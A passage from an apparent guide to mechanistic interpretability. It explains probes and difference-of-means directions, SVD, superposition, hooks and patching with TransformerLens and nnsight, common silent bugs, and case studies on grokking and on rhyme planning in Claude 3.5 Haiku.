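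A researcher who assumed the probe's weights show where the model represents the concept would wrongly include the second coordinate. Steering with those weights would also work badly. Scaled to length 1, the probe direction is $(0.74, -0.67)$, so adding it lowers the second coordinate, even though the concept's presence never lowers it. Any later layer that uses the second coordinate for something else would then receive an altered value.

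Multiplying the probe by the covariance matrix recovers the difference of means, since $\Sigma w = (1, 0)$. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) follows Haufe and colleagues in calling the probe direction a "filter" and the difference of means a "pattern". The filter is the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, and the pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

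Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the distinction on three language models with between 8 and 12 billion parameters. They moved gradually from one direction to the other with the formula

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the example above, $\lambda = 0$ gives the probe, with a second coordinate $-0.9$ times the first. The ratio shrinks to $-0.45$ at $\lambda = 1$ and $-0.08$ at $\lambda = 10$, and for very large $\lambda$ only the difference of means remains.

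They measured each direction as a probe by how often a random example with the concept scored higher than one without it. The best probes reached 96–98%, and the difference of means reached 60–89%. For steering, they adjusted every push so that it had the same side effect on unrelated text, and the best directions lay closer to the difference of means in all six combinations of model and concept. The best probes for truthfulness steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference of means, but the best probes for sentiment steered about equally well.

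The direction of a trained probe and the difference of means sometimes nearly coincide. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares the two on two models and reports average cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion. For honesty, the cosine was 0.94 on Llama and 0.80 on Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more. The paper also computes its probes from a formula, and notes that probes trained on few examples can point in a different direction. A researcher should therefore compute the cosine for their own data, use a probe for detection, and start from the difference of means for steering.

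The difference of means is not necessarily causal. If the French training texts are also longer than the English ones, subtracting the averages mixes length into the "French" direction, and the covariance matrix cannot separate the two. The researcher needs better-matched texts and an intervention to find out what the model uses, and interventions can also mislead.

### Rank and singular values

Each attention head in GPT-2 Small computes 64 numbers at a position and multiplies them by a matrix with 64 rows and 768 columns, so its output is always a weighted sum of the same 64 rows. The matrix has a rank of at most 64, so the head's outputs span at most 64 dimensions of the residual stream. The head cannot write along any direction perpendicular to all 64 rows. A researcher can establish this from the weights without running the model.

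A partial overlap again has to be compared with a baseline. A random unit vector in 768 dimensions has on average 64/768, or one twelfth, of its squared length inside a given 64-dimensional subspace, so its projection onto that subspace has a length of about 0.29. A projection of length 0.3 onto a head's output space is therefore not evidence that a direction has a special connection to that head.

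Singular value decomposition (SVD) shows in more detail what a matrix does. It rewrites any matrix $M$ as a sum of simple steps:

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each step takes the input's projection on $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along $u_i$. The input directions $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions $u_i$. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

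For the matrix with rows $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 5)$, the input directions are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, each scaled to length 1. The matrix sends $(1, 1)$ to $(3, 9)$ and $(1, -1)$ to $(3, -1)$, which are perpendicular because $9 - 9 = 0$. It stretches the first input by 6.71 and the second by 2.24, so keeping only the first direction would preserve most of the matrix's effect.

SVD of a head's weights gives a ranked list of what the head responds to and what it writes in response. *Beyond Components* applies SVD to circuits that earlier researchers had described as sets of whole heads. A "name mover" head, which helps the model pick the right name to end a sentence, turned out to have several functions along different singular directions. Some directions remained hard to interpret. SVD always returns perpendicular directions, and features in superposition are not perpendicular, so a singular direction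 may mix several features.

Researchers also apply SVD to activations. They put one activation in each row of a table, subtract the average activation from every row, and find the directions along which the activations vary most. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used this in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* to calculate an "effective rank", which equals the number of dimensions when all singular values are equal and falls as they become uneven. For example, singular values of 3 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.75 instead of 2.

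The combined output of a layer's attention heads had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. Wang and colleagues used this result when training SAEs on attention outputs by initializing the dictionary's directions inside the space the activations occupy, which reduced the share of directions that never became active from 87% to below 1%.

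Activations can have an effective rank of 90% and still crowd into a few directions, because effective rank gives the small directions more weight than cosine similarity does. For example, suppose activations in 100 dimensions vary ten times as widely along one direction as along each of the other 99. Their effective rank is about 88, but the standard deviation of the cosine between two of them is about 0.35, compared with 0.1 for random vectors, because the one large direction dominates the dot product. The remaining directions still matter to the model. Wang and colleagues had to keep 97% of the residual stream's dimensions to recover 99% of its predictive performance.

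### The geometry of superposition

A plane has only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features if they rarely occur together. Their directions can be 120 degrees apart, at $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. When only the first feature is active, the projections onto the three directions are 1, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, which leaves the correct answer. When the first two are active together, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and $-1$, so both features appear at half strength.

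In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough to study superposition fully, and found features arranged in regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The shapes may not carry over to language models, because these networks had simple artificial features, but the trade-off between the number of features and their interference should carry over.

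In a large model the interference comes from many small overlaps. If ten other features are active at strength 1 in random directions of a 768-dimensional residual stream, their combined effect on a projection has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10} \times 0.036$, about 0.11. With forty such features it is 0.23, which starts to obscure a feature of strength 1.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions a model needs for linear probes to recover each feature with small error in every case. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and they prove that the minimum is not much lower. Squaring the number of stored features therefore only doubles this requirement, but doubling the number active at once quadruples it. Non-linear recovery needs only about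 $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions.

Their analysis gives each feature two vectors. The model adds the representation vector to the activation when the feature is present, and the probe vector recovers the feature's strength. Suppose the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with a cosine of 0.6. An activation with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 is

$$2(1, 0) + 1(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)$$

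Projecting it onto the cat vector gives 2.6, which is too high. The probe vector $(1, -0.75)$ gives the correct strength, $2.6 - 0.6 = 2$, because it is perpendicular to the happy vector. Features can overlap heavily and still be recoverable, as long as each probe vector is nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors. Garg and colleagues show that a feature's probe and representation vectors can even be almost perpendicular to each other, although they must nearly coincide if all the vectors have lengths close to 1.

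An SAE also has two vectors for each dictionary entry. The encoder vector is used to calculate how active the entry is, and the decoder vector is used to rebuild the activation. Researchers have disagreed about which is the feature's "true" direction. According to Garg and colleagues, the encoder vector corresponds to the probe and the decoder vector to the representation, so the decoder vector is the natural one to steer with.

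### Features that are not single directions

There is good evidence that many features are directions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reviews work in which Anthropic researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's models and predictably changed the model's behaviour by amplifying that direction. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied models that produce both text and images. They computed a steering vector from 100 pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and added it while the model was generating an image. In one model, vectors computed from text had on average 84% of the effect of vectors computed from images. Steering between left and right mostly failed, even with vectors from the same medium as the output.

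Other concepts need more than one direction. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why language models arrange the months in a circle. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, and the paper proves that this symmetry produces the circle in word embeddings, which are simpler models that give each word one vector. Its predictions also matched the representations in large language models.

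Steering usually adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, which fails when the model represents a concept as a circle. If January is at $(1, 0)$, April at $(0, 1)$, July at $(-1, 0)$ and October at $(0, -1)$, the vector from January to April is $(-1, 1)$. Adding it to July gives $(-2, 1)$, which is off the circle and far from October. Moving forward three months requires a 90-degree rotation, so the vector to add depends on the starting month. A researcher could notice this by applying SVD to the average activations for the twelve months, which would give two equal nonzero singular values, whereas a single direction would give only one.

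Models can also represent quantities along curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how a model represents a scalar, such as the number of characters in a line of text, along a rippled curve. The ripples keep nearby values distinguishable without using many dimensions. SAE features capture the curve but split it into many small pieces, and the researcher must recognise that the pieces belong together. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with the size of numbers. Many SAE features responded selectively to size, but none became steadily more or less active as the numbers grew.

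It is less clear how common such structures are. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies a method that can detect them to one layer of Qwen 3.5, and finds that most units are close to a single direction, with a long tail of more complicated shapes. Researchers see that tail only if their method allows for it, and an ordinary SAE describes everything as a sum of directions. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead divides activation space into regions, each with a few directions of its own, because activations fill many dimensions overall but vary in only a few near any one point.

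These findings are evidence against the idea that every feature is one direction, but they don't make linear algebra less useful. The representations of the months lie in a plane, and two linear probes can recover a position on a circle. A researcher needs to look for planes and curves as well as lines before concluding that a concept is absent.

### Mathematics that practitioners leave out

Nanda and Smith's early list of prerequisites classed SVD and eigenvectors as extras. Nanda's list in the 2025 guide includes SVD and the difference between low-rank and full-rank matrices.

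His advice to skip mathematics beyond the basics holds up well against recent research. Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound with Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, and Karkada and colleagues derive the shapes of their curves analytically. A researcher can use both results without being able to reproduce either proof. Proving new results of this kind takes much more mathematics, but most projects don't require it.

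Neither list of prerequisites includes covariance, which is a more serious omission. A researcher needs it to see why a probe gives weight to an irrelevant coordinate and why a cosine of 0.3 can be unremarkable. It takes an afternoon to learn from two-dimensional examples, and it is more useful to a beginner than eigenvectors learned without data to apply them to.

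## Exploratory coding: hooks, patching and plots

To subtract a direction from an activation, a researcher first has to capture the activation. When a language model runs normally, the software computes the residual stream, passes it from layer to layer, and discards it. Most of the code in mechanistic interpretability captures these activations partway through a run, changes some of them, and plots the results. The programs are usually short, but many mistakes in them still produce a plausible plot.

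### How a hook works

A PyTorch network is made of modules, such as layers and MLPs. A hook is a function that the researcher attaches to a module. Each time the module finishes its calculation, PyTorch passes the result to the hook before any later module receives it. The hook can copy the activation and return nothing, which leaves the run unchanged, or it can return new numbers for the later modules to use instead.

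This pseudocode copies the activation at one token from a run on prompt A into a run on prompt B:

```
function read(activation):
    saved = copy of activation

function overwrite(activation):
    activation[token 5] = saved[token 5]
    return activation

attach read to layer 6
run the model on prompt A
remove read

attach overwrite to layer 6
run the model on prompt B
remove overwrite
```

In the second run, layers 1 to 6 process prompt B normally. The hook then replaces the vector at token 5, and layers 7 to 12 run on the result. To ablate a direction, the researcher changes one line so that the hook subtracts the activation's projection onto it. To steer the model, she makes the hook add a multiple of a vector.

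Beginners often forget to copy the activation and remove the hook. Without the copy, `saved` can refer to the same memory as the activation, so a later edit also changes the saved values. A hook that isn't removed alters every later run, including those meant as untouched baselines.

### TransformerLens and nnsight

Two libraries handle most of this work. Nanda explains in the TransformerLens README that he created the library after he left Anthropic and found very little open software for studying a model's internals. Its `run_with_cache` call runs the model and returns its activations under fixed names, while `run_with_hooks` runs the model with the researcher's hooks attached. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes hook points that follow the same pattern in every supported model, so code written for one model needs few changes for another.

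In older versions of TransformerLens, the developers had to fit every architecture into the library's own transformer code. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that this made new models slow to add, and that any difference from the original code was a hidden source of bugs. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, instead attaches hook points to the original code from Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models. It supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. DepScope listed version 3.1.0 of *transformer-lens* on 30 April. Newer versions probably exist, since Larson planned rapid patch releases.

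Version 3 also changed a default, which can alter results without an error message. Older versions adjusted a model's weights on loading. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the new loader leaves them alone unless the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode`. One adjustment subtracts the average logit from every logit. In a model with only three tokens, raw logits of 12 for "Paris", 7 for "Rome" and 5 for "London" would become 4, −1 and −3. The probabilities don't change, and "Paris" leads "Rome" by 5 either way, but a researcher who plots the logit of "Paris" alone gets 4 with the old default and 12 with the new one.

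The current version of nnsight is 0.8.4, according to the entry for it in the Python package index, PyPI's *nnsight*. With nnsight, the researcher doesn't write hooks. She opens a "trace" and writes ordinary Python about the model's internal values, in the order in which the model computes them:

```
with model.trace("I went to the park and"):
    model.transformer.h[6].output[:] += 5 * happy
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
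```

This adds a "happy" vector, multiplied by five, to the residual stream at every token as it leaves block 6, and keeps the final logits. *NNsight and NDIF* shows an intervention written with plain PyTorch hooks alongside the nnsight version, which is shorter. With `remote=True`, nnsight can run the same experiment on a hosted model too large for the researcher's own machine. *pyvene* (2024) describes another library, in which researchers specify interventions in a configuration format and can also train them.

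Whichever library researchers use, they need to know what each name refers to. In GPT-2, a block's `output` is the whole residual stream, including what was there before the block added to it. The opening example in nnsight's documentation sets the output of block 0 to zero to demonstrate the syntax. Someone who copied that line to ablate the first layer would also delete the token vectors, so the remaining layers would receive no information about the words in the prompt.

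### Patching one activation

Activation patching needs three runs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in". The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt, saves the activations, and records the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". She then runs the corrupted prompt and records the same difference. In the third run, she uses the corrupted prompt again, with one activation replaced by its saved value from the clean run.

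Suppose the three logit differences are 3.5, −1.5 and 2.0. The share of the clean behaviour that the patch recovered is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.0 - (-1.5)}{3.5 - (-1.5)} = \frac{3.5}{5.0} = 0.7$$

A share of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it restored the clean result. The share can fall outside that range, and a negative share means the clean activation pushed the model further towards "Rome".

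The formula can give inflated shares when the model barely distinguishes the two prompts. If the clean difference is 0.3 and the corrupted one 0.2, a patch that gives 0.5 has a share of 3. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the letters in a word, avoids this by keeping only pairs where the clean score is above zero and exceeds the corrupted score by more than 0.5. Its results therefore describe only prompts on which the model was already doing reasonably well.

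Researchers could measure the probability of "Paris" instead, but this can hide components that matter. Suppose four attention heads each add 3 to the logit difference, which is −6 in the corrupted run and 6 in the clean run. Patching any one of them recovers a share of 0.25. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, the probability of "Paris" is 0.2% in the corrupted run and 99.8% in the clean one, and patching one head raises it only to 4.7%. Each head then seems to recover less than a twentieth of the effect, so a researcher might dismiss all four. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends using several measures, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits.

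The direction of the patch also matters. Pasting clean activations into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Pasting corrupted activations into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the clean ones were necessary. Suppose two heads can each supply "Paris" alone. Denoising one restores the answer, but noising one changes nothing because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, denoising one changes nothing, but noising one destroys the answer. Researchers therefore need to patch in both directions to learn whether a head is sufficient, necessary or both.

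She also has to choose how to corrupt the prompt. With the Colosseum prompt, patching finds the activations that distinguish the two landmarks, but not the ones that make the model answer with a city, because both runs contain those. To study them, she might use "The Eiffel Tower is made of" as the corrupted prompt. The letter-counting study changed the word, the letter to count, or both, which helps to separate the parts of the model that process each. Some researchers instead add random noise to the landmark's token vectors. Noise is easy to apply to any prompt, but it doesn't supply a natural wrong answer such as "Rome" to compare with "Paris".

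### Estimating 180 patches at once

A researcher patches the residual stream at each layer and token to find where the model stores the landmark. With 12 layers and 15 tokens, this takes 180 patched runs, plus two for the baselines. GPT-2 Small also has 12 attention heads in each layer, so patching every head at every token would take 2,160 runs. If each run takes a twentieth of a second, patching the heads would take 108 seconds for one pair of prompts and three hours for 100 pairs.

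Attribution patching estimates all of these results from two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves its activations, then does the same with the corrupted prompt. The backward pass starts from the logit difference on the corrupted prompt and computes its gradient at every activation. The gradient gives, for each coordinate, how fast the logit difference would rise if that coordinate increased. *Conversations* (2025) sets out the calculation for each activation $a$ with gradient $g$:

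$$\text{estimated change} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot g_{\text{corrupted}}$$

For example, if the clean activation is $(2, 1)$, the corrupted one is $(0, 2)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, -1)$, the activations differ by $(2, -1)$, and the dot product of that difference with the gradient is $1 + 1 = 2$. If the clean and corrupted logit differences are again 3.5 and −1.5, the estimated share is 2 out of 5, or 0.4. One backward pass produces every gradient because it runs from the output back to the first layer.

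The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes linearly between the corrupted activation and the clean one, so it fails when the change is nonlinear. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is −0.1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. The neuron's output stays at zero for small changes around −0.1, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero, no matter how much changing the input to 3 would affect the logit difference.

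Attention can make attribution patching underestimate or overestimate an effect. When a head divides its attention between two tokens, the weight on one of them follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose the logit difference depends on a number $x$ through such a curve, $10/(1 + e^{-x})$, with $x = -4$ in the corrupted run and $x = 4$ in the clean run. Patching would raise the logit difference by 9.6, but the slope at −4 is only 0.18, so attribution patching predicts a rise of $8 \times 0.18$, or 1.4. If $x$ went from 0 to 8 instead, the slope at the start would be 2.5, so attribution patching would predict a rise of 20, but the true rise would be 5.

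Averaging the slope at several points between the two runs improves the estimate. In the example that went from −4 to 4, the slopes at −3, −1, 1 and 3 average 1.21, which predicts 9.7. But each point needs its own forward and backward pass. The straight-line assumption is safer for small changes, such as replacing one head's output, than for replacing the whole residual stream. Attribution patching is therefore good for deciding where to look. Before relying on it, a researcher can run real patches on the twenty locations with the largest estimates and on twenty random ones, since a location with a real effect but an estimate of zero would never appear in the top twenty.

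### Reading the plots

Researchers usually draw a patching grid as a heatmap, with tokens along the bottom, layers up the side, and colour showing the share recovered. In the Eiffel Tower example, the bright cells would typically be at the landmark's tokens in early layers and at the last token in late layers. Attention heads copy the information to the end of the prompt in the layers where the bright cells shift between these positions, so a researcher would look for individual heads there.

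Some cells in the heatmap have known values, so they test the code. Before the first layer, patching a token that is the same in both prompts must recover exactly 0. If the prompts differ in only one token, patching that token there must recover exactly 1. After the last layer, the share recovered must be 1 at the final token and 0 everywhere else, because no later step moves information between tokens. If any of these cells is wrong, the code has a bug and the researcher shouldn't interpret the others.

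Plotting software often stretches the colour scale to fit the data, so a grid whose largest effect is 0.02 looks as strong as one that reaches 0.7. Using the same scale from −1 to 1 for every grid, with white at zero, prevents this. Averages can also hide differences between prompts. If 100 prompt pairs have an average share of 0.5, the patch may have half worked on every pair, or fully worked on 50 and not at all on the rest. A histogram shows which.

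An attention plot is a square grid with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it can attend to. To look for induction heads, researchers run the model on a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once. For each token in the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that came after it in the first copy, 49 positions back, so the plot shows a diagonal stripe. A bright first column is less informative because many heads put most of their weight on the first token whatever the text is.

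Line plots are useful for the logit lens. In a plot of logit difference against layer, a sudden rise marks the layers that determine the answer. Scatter plots suit comparisons between two measurements of the same thing, such as estimated and real patching effects, where points far from the diagonal are poor estimates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends putting all results in one large table, with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each measure, and making many plots from it. Researchers can then investigate new questions using old results without rerunning the model.

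Some plots need no code. The website Neuronpedia has a circuit tracer, which draws a graph of the features behind an output, and a steering tool, both listed in the menu of its blog, *The Residual Stream*. Nanda suggests that beginners use such a graph to form a hypothesis about a small Gemma model and then check it by another method, such as changing the prompt.

### Practising at speed

Researchers need some preparation to meet Nanda's target of a new plot every few minutes. Loading a model can take longer than running it, so they keep it in memory in a notebook, a document that runs code in separate pieces and displays each result below it. They save activations they will need again and start with a small model and a few prompts. Before any experiment that will take more than 30 minutes, Nanda also advises asking whether something quicker would reveal as much. In the head-patching example,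 attribution patching would cut the three hours to well under a minute.

Many beginners learn to do this with the exercises from ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers. Callum McDougall's ARENA tutorials on interpretability use TransformerLens and come with solutions. In three of them, learners build GPT-2 from scratch, learn the library by looking for induction heads, and repeat a well-known circuit analysis, including the patching. Nanda considers the parts on tooling, direct observation and patching essential, and says learners can skim or skip the part on training SAEs. He wants them to type the code themselves and use a language model only as a tutor.

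Exercises have known answers and working starter code, so they teach little about what to do when lost. Recorded research sessions fill some of that gap. In *Real-Time Research Recording*, Nanda trained a small transformer without the usual information about token order to see whether it could infer token positions anyway, and a two-layer model could. The recording includes the 15 minutes he spent debugging spikes in the training loss. A viewer later suggested that he had typed "max" where he needed "min" in the learning-rate schedule. The rate was meant to climb for 100 steps and then stay level. With "max", it stayed level for the first 100 steps, so training looked healthy at first, and then it kept climbing, reaching ten times the intended value by step 1,000.

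### Bugs that raise no error

Nanda at least had the loss spikes as a visible sign. In the happiness exercise, a beginner builds a steering vector from 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. It is good practice partly because its typical mistakes produce no visible sign.

The anomalous first token doesn't cancel when the learner subtracts the sad average from the happy one if the two sets of prompts differ in length. Suppose activations at most tokens have a length of about 100, and the one at the first token has a length of 3,000 and is nearly the same in every text. If her happy prompts have 10 tokens each and her sad prompts 12, the first token contributes 300 to the happy average and 250 to the sad one. Her "happiness" vector then has a component of length 50 that reflects only the length of the prompts.

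A learner can misjudge a steering vector if she doesn't tune its coefficient, the number she multiplies it by. If the coefficient is too small, GPT-2's text doesn't change, and she may conclude that the model has no direction for happiness. If it is too large, the model repeats itself or writes nonsense, and a language model asked only to rate happiness may still give "wonderful wonderful wonderful" a high score. At each coefficient she tries, she should score the text for sense as well as happiness, and read some of it. A random vector of the same length is a useful comparison, because any large push can change a model's text.

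The wrong chat format is harder to catch, since the answers may get only slightly worse. Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers around each turn, and the markers differ between model families. If the researcher leaves them out or uses another family's, all the activations she collects come from a kind of input that users never give the model. Nanda recommends looking for the documented format and comparing the model's scores on a standard test with the developer's published scores.

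Other silent bugs have cheap checks:

| Bug | What the researcher sees | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The two prompts split into different numbers of tokens | A noisy patching grid | Print both lists of tokens side by side |
| Averages include the padding that makes short prompts as long as the others | A direction that partly tracks prompt length | Count the tokens in each average |
| A hook from an earlier experiment is still attached | Baselines that drift during the day | Rerun the first baseline and compare |
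| The code counts layers from 0 and the researcher from 1 | Effects one layer away from where they belong | Patch the cells with known answers |
| Notebook pieces ran out of order | A result that nobody can reproduce | Restart the notebook and run it from the top |

The problem in the first row affects even the Eiffel Tower prompt. In GPT-2, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" has eight words but ten tokens, because "Eiffel Tower" takes up four. Unless the landmark in the other prompt also takes up four, the later tokens don't line up.

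Small numerical differences are seldom serious, but they can matter in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many alternative MLPs. A tiny rounding error can change which MLPs a token goes to. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that when one such model, Mixtral, ran at reduced precision, the errors in its logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002 compared with the standard version. That is negligible beside a logit difference of 5, but not beside effects of a few thousandths.

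### When hacky code is good enough

Nanda considers knowing when to write hacky code and when to write careful code a skill in itself. On the first day of a project, researchers make most plots to decide what to plot next. If a plot is wrong, the researcher usually finds out within the hour, when the follow-up makes no sense, and has lost a few minutes. Tidying the code would take more time than the mistakes do.

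That reasoning doesn't apply to code that many results depend on. A patching function that she will use in fifty experiments is worth half an hour of testing, because a bug in it would make all fifty results consistent but wrong. The simplest test is to patch a run into itself, which must change nothing. Scripts that build datasets need the same care, because their faults show up in every later result and look like facts about the model. Jobs that run overnight also need it, because a crash or a typo wastes a day.

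Code should meet an even higher standard when a researcher publishes it. Nanda recommends sharing code, data and models where practical and, if there is time, checking that everything runs on a fresh machine. If an AI tool wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he advises rewriting it by hand before publishing. Large companies expect more engineering skill than this because their researchers work in code that hundreds of other people also use.

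## Case histories: how researchers got from messy evidence to a hypothesis

Once a plot has passed the checks for bugs, the researcher still has to explain what it shows. Practitioners' guides describe this step only in general terms, but published investigations give more detail about what researchers noticed, which explanations they considered and how they chose between them.

### A network that adds by rotating

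Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, repeatedly using the same 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered those pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer the other pairs correctly. OpenAI researchers had discovered this delay, known as grokking. It was puzzling because the network saw no new data in the meantime.

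Nanda thought he should be able to reverse engineer such a small network. His co-author Tom Lieberum stripped it down to a minimal version and made the first odd observation, that its activations rose and fell in regular cycles as the inputs changed. For example, a plot of one neuron's activation for every pair of inputs showed a repeating pattern.

A periodic pattern suggests trying a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A table of random numbers would contain all 56 possible frequencies in similar amounts. In the network's table of vectors for the input numbers, only six frequencies had more than negligible amplitudes, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five. Nanda told AXRP that, even with this clue, he stared at the weights for a week and a half before he understood the algorithm, then refined his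 account for another week or two.

The network treats each number as a rotation. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes a turn of $k \times a/113$ of a full circle. Turning by $a$ and then by $b$ gives the turn for $a + b$, and going past a full circle does the wrapping around. For each candidate answer $c$, the network in effect turns back by $c$ and checks how close it is to the starting point:

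$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Here $k$ takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each wave. Every cosine is 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. Eight steps at frequency 14 make 112/113 of a full turn, so an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998 at that frequency, compared with 1 for the right answer. At the other four frequencies it scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five count equally, the wrong answer totals 1.4 and the right one 5.

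The waves could still have been a by-product that the network didn't use, so the team ablated them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) significantly, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. The team also deleted the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the five waves, a sine and a cosine for each. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. It is hard to see why keeping only the frequencies in the hypothesis would improve the network unless the hypothesis were largely right.

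One earlier explanation of grokking was that training wanders at random until it happens on a general solution. To find out when the algorithm appeared, Nanda removed the five frequencies at each stage of training and measured how much worse the network did on its training data. The damage grew steadily from about pass 1,400, whereas it should have appeared suddenly if the algorithm had. The network's answers to new pairs didn't improve sharply until after pass 9,400, so the general algorithm had been growing while the network still relied on memorised answers. The sharp improvement came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised part.

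That measurement requires the five frequencies of the finished network, so it can't be used to predict when another network will grok. Of the 512 neurons, 79 didn't fit a single wave well enough to meet the team's standard, and Nanda could only guess why the last stage was so abrupt. In his review of the original write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, he says he "semi-accidentally" picked a problem on which this kind of work was unusually easy, and that people overrate the specific algorithm.

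Later work narrowed the claim. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which different training settings led networks to learn different mechanisms for the same task. Researchers took longer to explain why the waves emerge at all. Nanda had noticed that the direction that would end up encoding a particular wave was already partly aligned with it before training, more than he expected by chance. He linked this to the "lottery ticket" idea, that some parts of a network start out near a useful solution and training strengthens them, though he admits he hadn't properly read the paper on it at the time. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) develops an explanation of this type for a simpler network and supports it with a mathematical analysis.

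### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

In the modular-addition case, the first odd observation pointed towards the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic instead started with a definite guess about how a language model writes rhymes, and the evidence went against it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

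The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing the line one word at a time. Features for the rhyme and features for the meaning would combine to favour "rabbit" only at the end. The alternative was that the model plans ahead, so that a candidate for the last word is active before the line starts and influences the words that lead to it.

To trace the computation, the team replaced the model's MLPs with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raised or lowered which others on one prompt. Working back from "rabbit", they found important features on the line-break token, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active there.

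The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original, so the team then changed activations in the original model. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break, which the improvisation account doesn't predict. Suppressing only "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line, which now led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

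Some checks of this kind are weaker than they look. When Lindsey and colleagues changed a feature, they held activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer had to match the graph's direct connections, whatever the model would otherwise have done. They therefore relied most on changes in the model's output, which the procedure doesn't guarantee. They also labeled the features before measuring the interventions' effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

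The 70% figure shows that the model will use a word placed at the line break, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model puts one there unaided. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the replacement model lacked the right features or because the original model doesn't always plan.

Anthropic's detailed circuit came from one couplet, but Anthropic also ran a test on 25 poems. Researchers on a follow-up project were therefore unfair to complain, in a report to the funding site Manifund, that Anthropic had offered a single piece of evidence from a single prompt. The follow-ups support a narrower claim. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits in other models that parallel those in Haiku. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui trained linear probes on three families of open models and could decode the upcoming rhyme at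 the line break in all three. When they patched activations, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition, counting a representation as a plan only if it causes both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. By that standard, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. So there is good evidence that Haiku had a rhyme ready in the carrot couplet, but much less evidence that language models generally plan ahead.

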